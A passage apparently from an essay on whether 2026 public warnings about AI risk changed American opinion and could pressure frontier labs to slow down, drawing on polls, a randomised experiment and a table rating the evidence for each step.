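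Public opinion of AI had also begun to worsen well before Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a growing number of Americans saw AI as harmful in daily life. In July YouGov found that 63% of respondents, including 56% of Republicans, thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Other polls followed within weeks of the September warnings. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appeared on 16 September, and on 30 September Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. These figures are not comparable with the 46% of April 2023 because the questions were different. When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, a wording that includes AI, only 41% were concerned.

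YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, is consistent with the warnings having had an effect. But people may have been reacting instead to the Hugging Face break-in, which Amodei's essay discussed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is close to what Amodei had asked for. Most already thought in July that AI was moving too fast, so he may have been following public opinion as much as leading it.

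### From worried people to slower labs

For public concern to slow a lab, somebody has to put pressure on it. Researchers have measured the first steps much better than the later ones:

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A warning makes people think AI more dangerous | Measured in randomised experiments; small effect |
| Bad news about AI increases support for regulation | Measured in a randomised experiment, but only for news about the environment |
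| Worried people vote differently | Polls of opinion, not of its effect on votes |
| Legislators respond to worried voters | Statements by individual politicians |
| Recruits avoid careless labs | Mainly companies' own accounts |
| Customers leave careless labs | Stated intentions, which point both ways |
| A lab slows down because of any of these | Not measured |

In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the negative text raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by about 5 points on the scale from -100 to 100, much less than the 29 points by which it moved beliefs. People can evidently become a lot more pessimistic about AI without wanting much more done about it.

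Voters who want something done may not want slower development. In a poll reported by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. A politician could satisfy many of these people by moving a data centre. Voters also doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly. When Fox News asked about this, 39% expressed confidence in 2023 and 36% in 2026, according to the same article.

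Polls may understate what voters would do after a disaster. In a discussion published by The Argument, its director of political data compared AI with abortion, where polls hadn't shown how much the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened. If AI is similar, an incident could turn a mild preference into votes, and years of warnings might help by giving voters an explanation in advance.

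Much less is known about legislators. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023, notes that researchers have studied politicians' views of AI less than those of the public or experts. After the September warnings, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for the country to "pump the brakes" until it had safety rules, Common Dreams reported. His statement alone doesn't show whether voters, Coxon or his own earlier opinions prompted it.

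Most of the evidence about recruits comes from Amodei's account of why people joined Anthropic. Researchers could also run an experiment, showing engineers job offers from labs with different safety records and measuring how much extra pay they wanted from the careless lab.

Customers seem hard to deter. Brodeur and colleagues' negative text lowered people's stated intention to use AI by about 9 points, but it didn't detectably change their willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription. Only 397 participants already had a subscription, too few to show whether the text made them more likely to cancel. Quinnipiac's March poll found that Americans were using AI more even as their opinion of it worsened. Sales would therefore have given a lab little reason to slow down.

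No experiment on the public has shown that warnings made a lab slow down, and an experiment that could show this would be very hard to design. Researchers can show different headlines to thousands of readers, but there are only a few frontier labs, and their executives all see the same news.
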